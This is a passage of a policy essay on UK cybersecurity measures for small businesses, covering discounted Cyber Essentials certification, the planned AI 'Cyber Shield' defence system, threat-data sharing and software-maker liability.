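*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends that governments provide security audits for small firms or pay part of the cost. Since November, Britain has offered something simpler, a 75 per cent discount for small and medium-sized businesses on Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections. They now pay £80 to £125 plus VAT. DCMS reports that under a related scheme, more than 230 businesses can refer smaller suppliers for free certification, and some of those suppliers also get an adviser. If a significant attack costs £195,000, a £125 certificate pays for itself if it cuts the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Putting the protections in place may cost much more than the certificate, so the adviser could be the most valuable part of the offer.

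Cyber Shield is more ambitious but further off. It will begin with government networks and critical infrastructure, and their owners will control the agents, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. One of its six planned functions, automated scanning of British networks, already exists in some form. Fully autonomous repair does not exist yet, and the NCSC doubts that automated response is ready. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants the system working within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

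£25 million of Cyber Shield's £60 million will go to a fund for British AI and security companies. The government will spend another £70 million on a centre that uses AI to find flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan reports that AI tools have already found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector.

Critics say more AI agents won't fix the causes of most breaches. In SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge*, Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse says attackers usually get in because organisations fail at basics such as patching and controlling access. Michael Adjei of Illumio, another security firm, adds that organisations with old systems and slow patching won't be able to act at machine speed. These objections are fair for the next few years, but Cyber Shield is mainly a response to attacks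 the government expects later.

Most small firms fall outside its first stage anyway. The government's plan for protecting the wider economy was first due by the end of 2025, and officials now hope to publish it on 9 December 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

Sharing threat data could be much cheaper, because sending a warning to one more firm costs almost nothing. Cyber Shield's agents would generate and share this data, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input on a national agentic*. But Bono argues that companies tend to share too little because most of the benefit goes to others. A supplier that admits to a breach may also lose customers. One proposal cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* would protect companies from some government scrutiny if they reported near misses. A warning only helps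 a firm that can act on it. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, but the company still missed the vulnerable application.

None of these four remedies gives software makers much reason to sell safer products, but liability might. Surnow wants the US government to decide whether customers can hold software makers responsible for insecure products, as they can with carmakers for unsafe cars. Surnow considers it unfair to make the attacked company pay if it took reasonable care and the flaw was in a supplier's product. If suppliers had to pay, they would have a reason to search their code for flaws before release, when one repair protects every customer.

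It would be hard to define which flaws a careful maker should have found, because next year's model may find some that nobody could reasonably have found this year. Holding makers liable for every flaw would be unfair, but a fixed list of precautions could soon be out of date. The law would also need to protect volunteers who give their code away, or some of them might stop.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* proposes a standard of this kind for companies that hold personal data. People could sue a company after a breach if it had neglected reasonable practices set out in law, and the government could tighten those requirements over time. The threat of lawsuits would probably work better on large companies, since small ones may not know the rules or may not expect anyone to sue. Britain has so far relied on a voluntary code for software makers. In November, another 14 organisations agreed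 to promote it.

New liability rules would also do little about software already in use. A hospital may depend on a program whose maker closed ten years ago, so there is no company left to sue or to write a patch. Someone would have to pay for a replacement and for the staff to install it, which could cost far more than the tokens needed to find the flaws.
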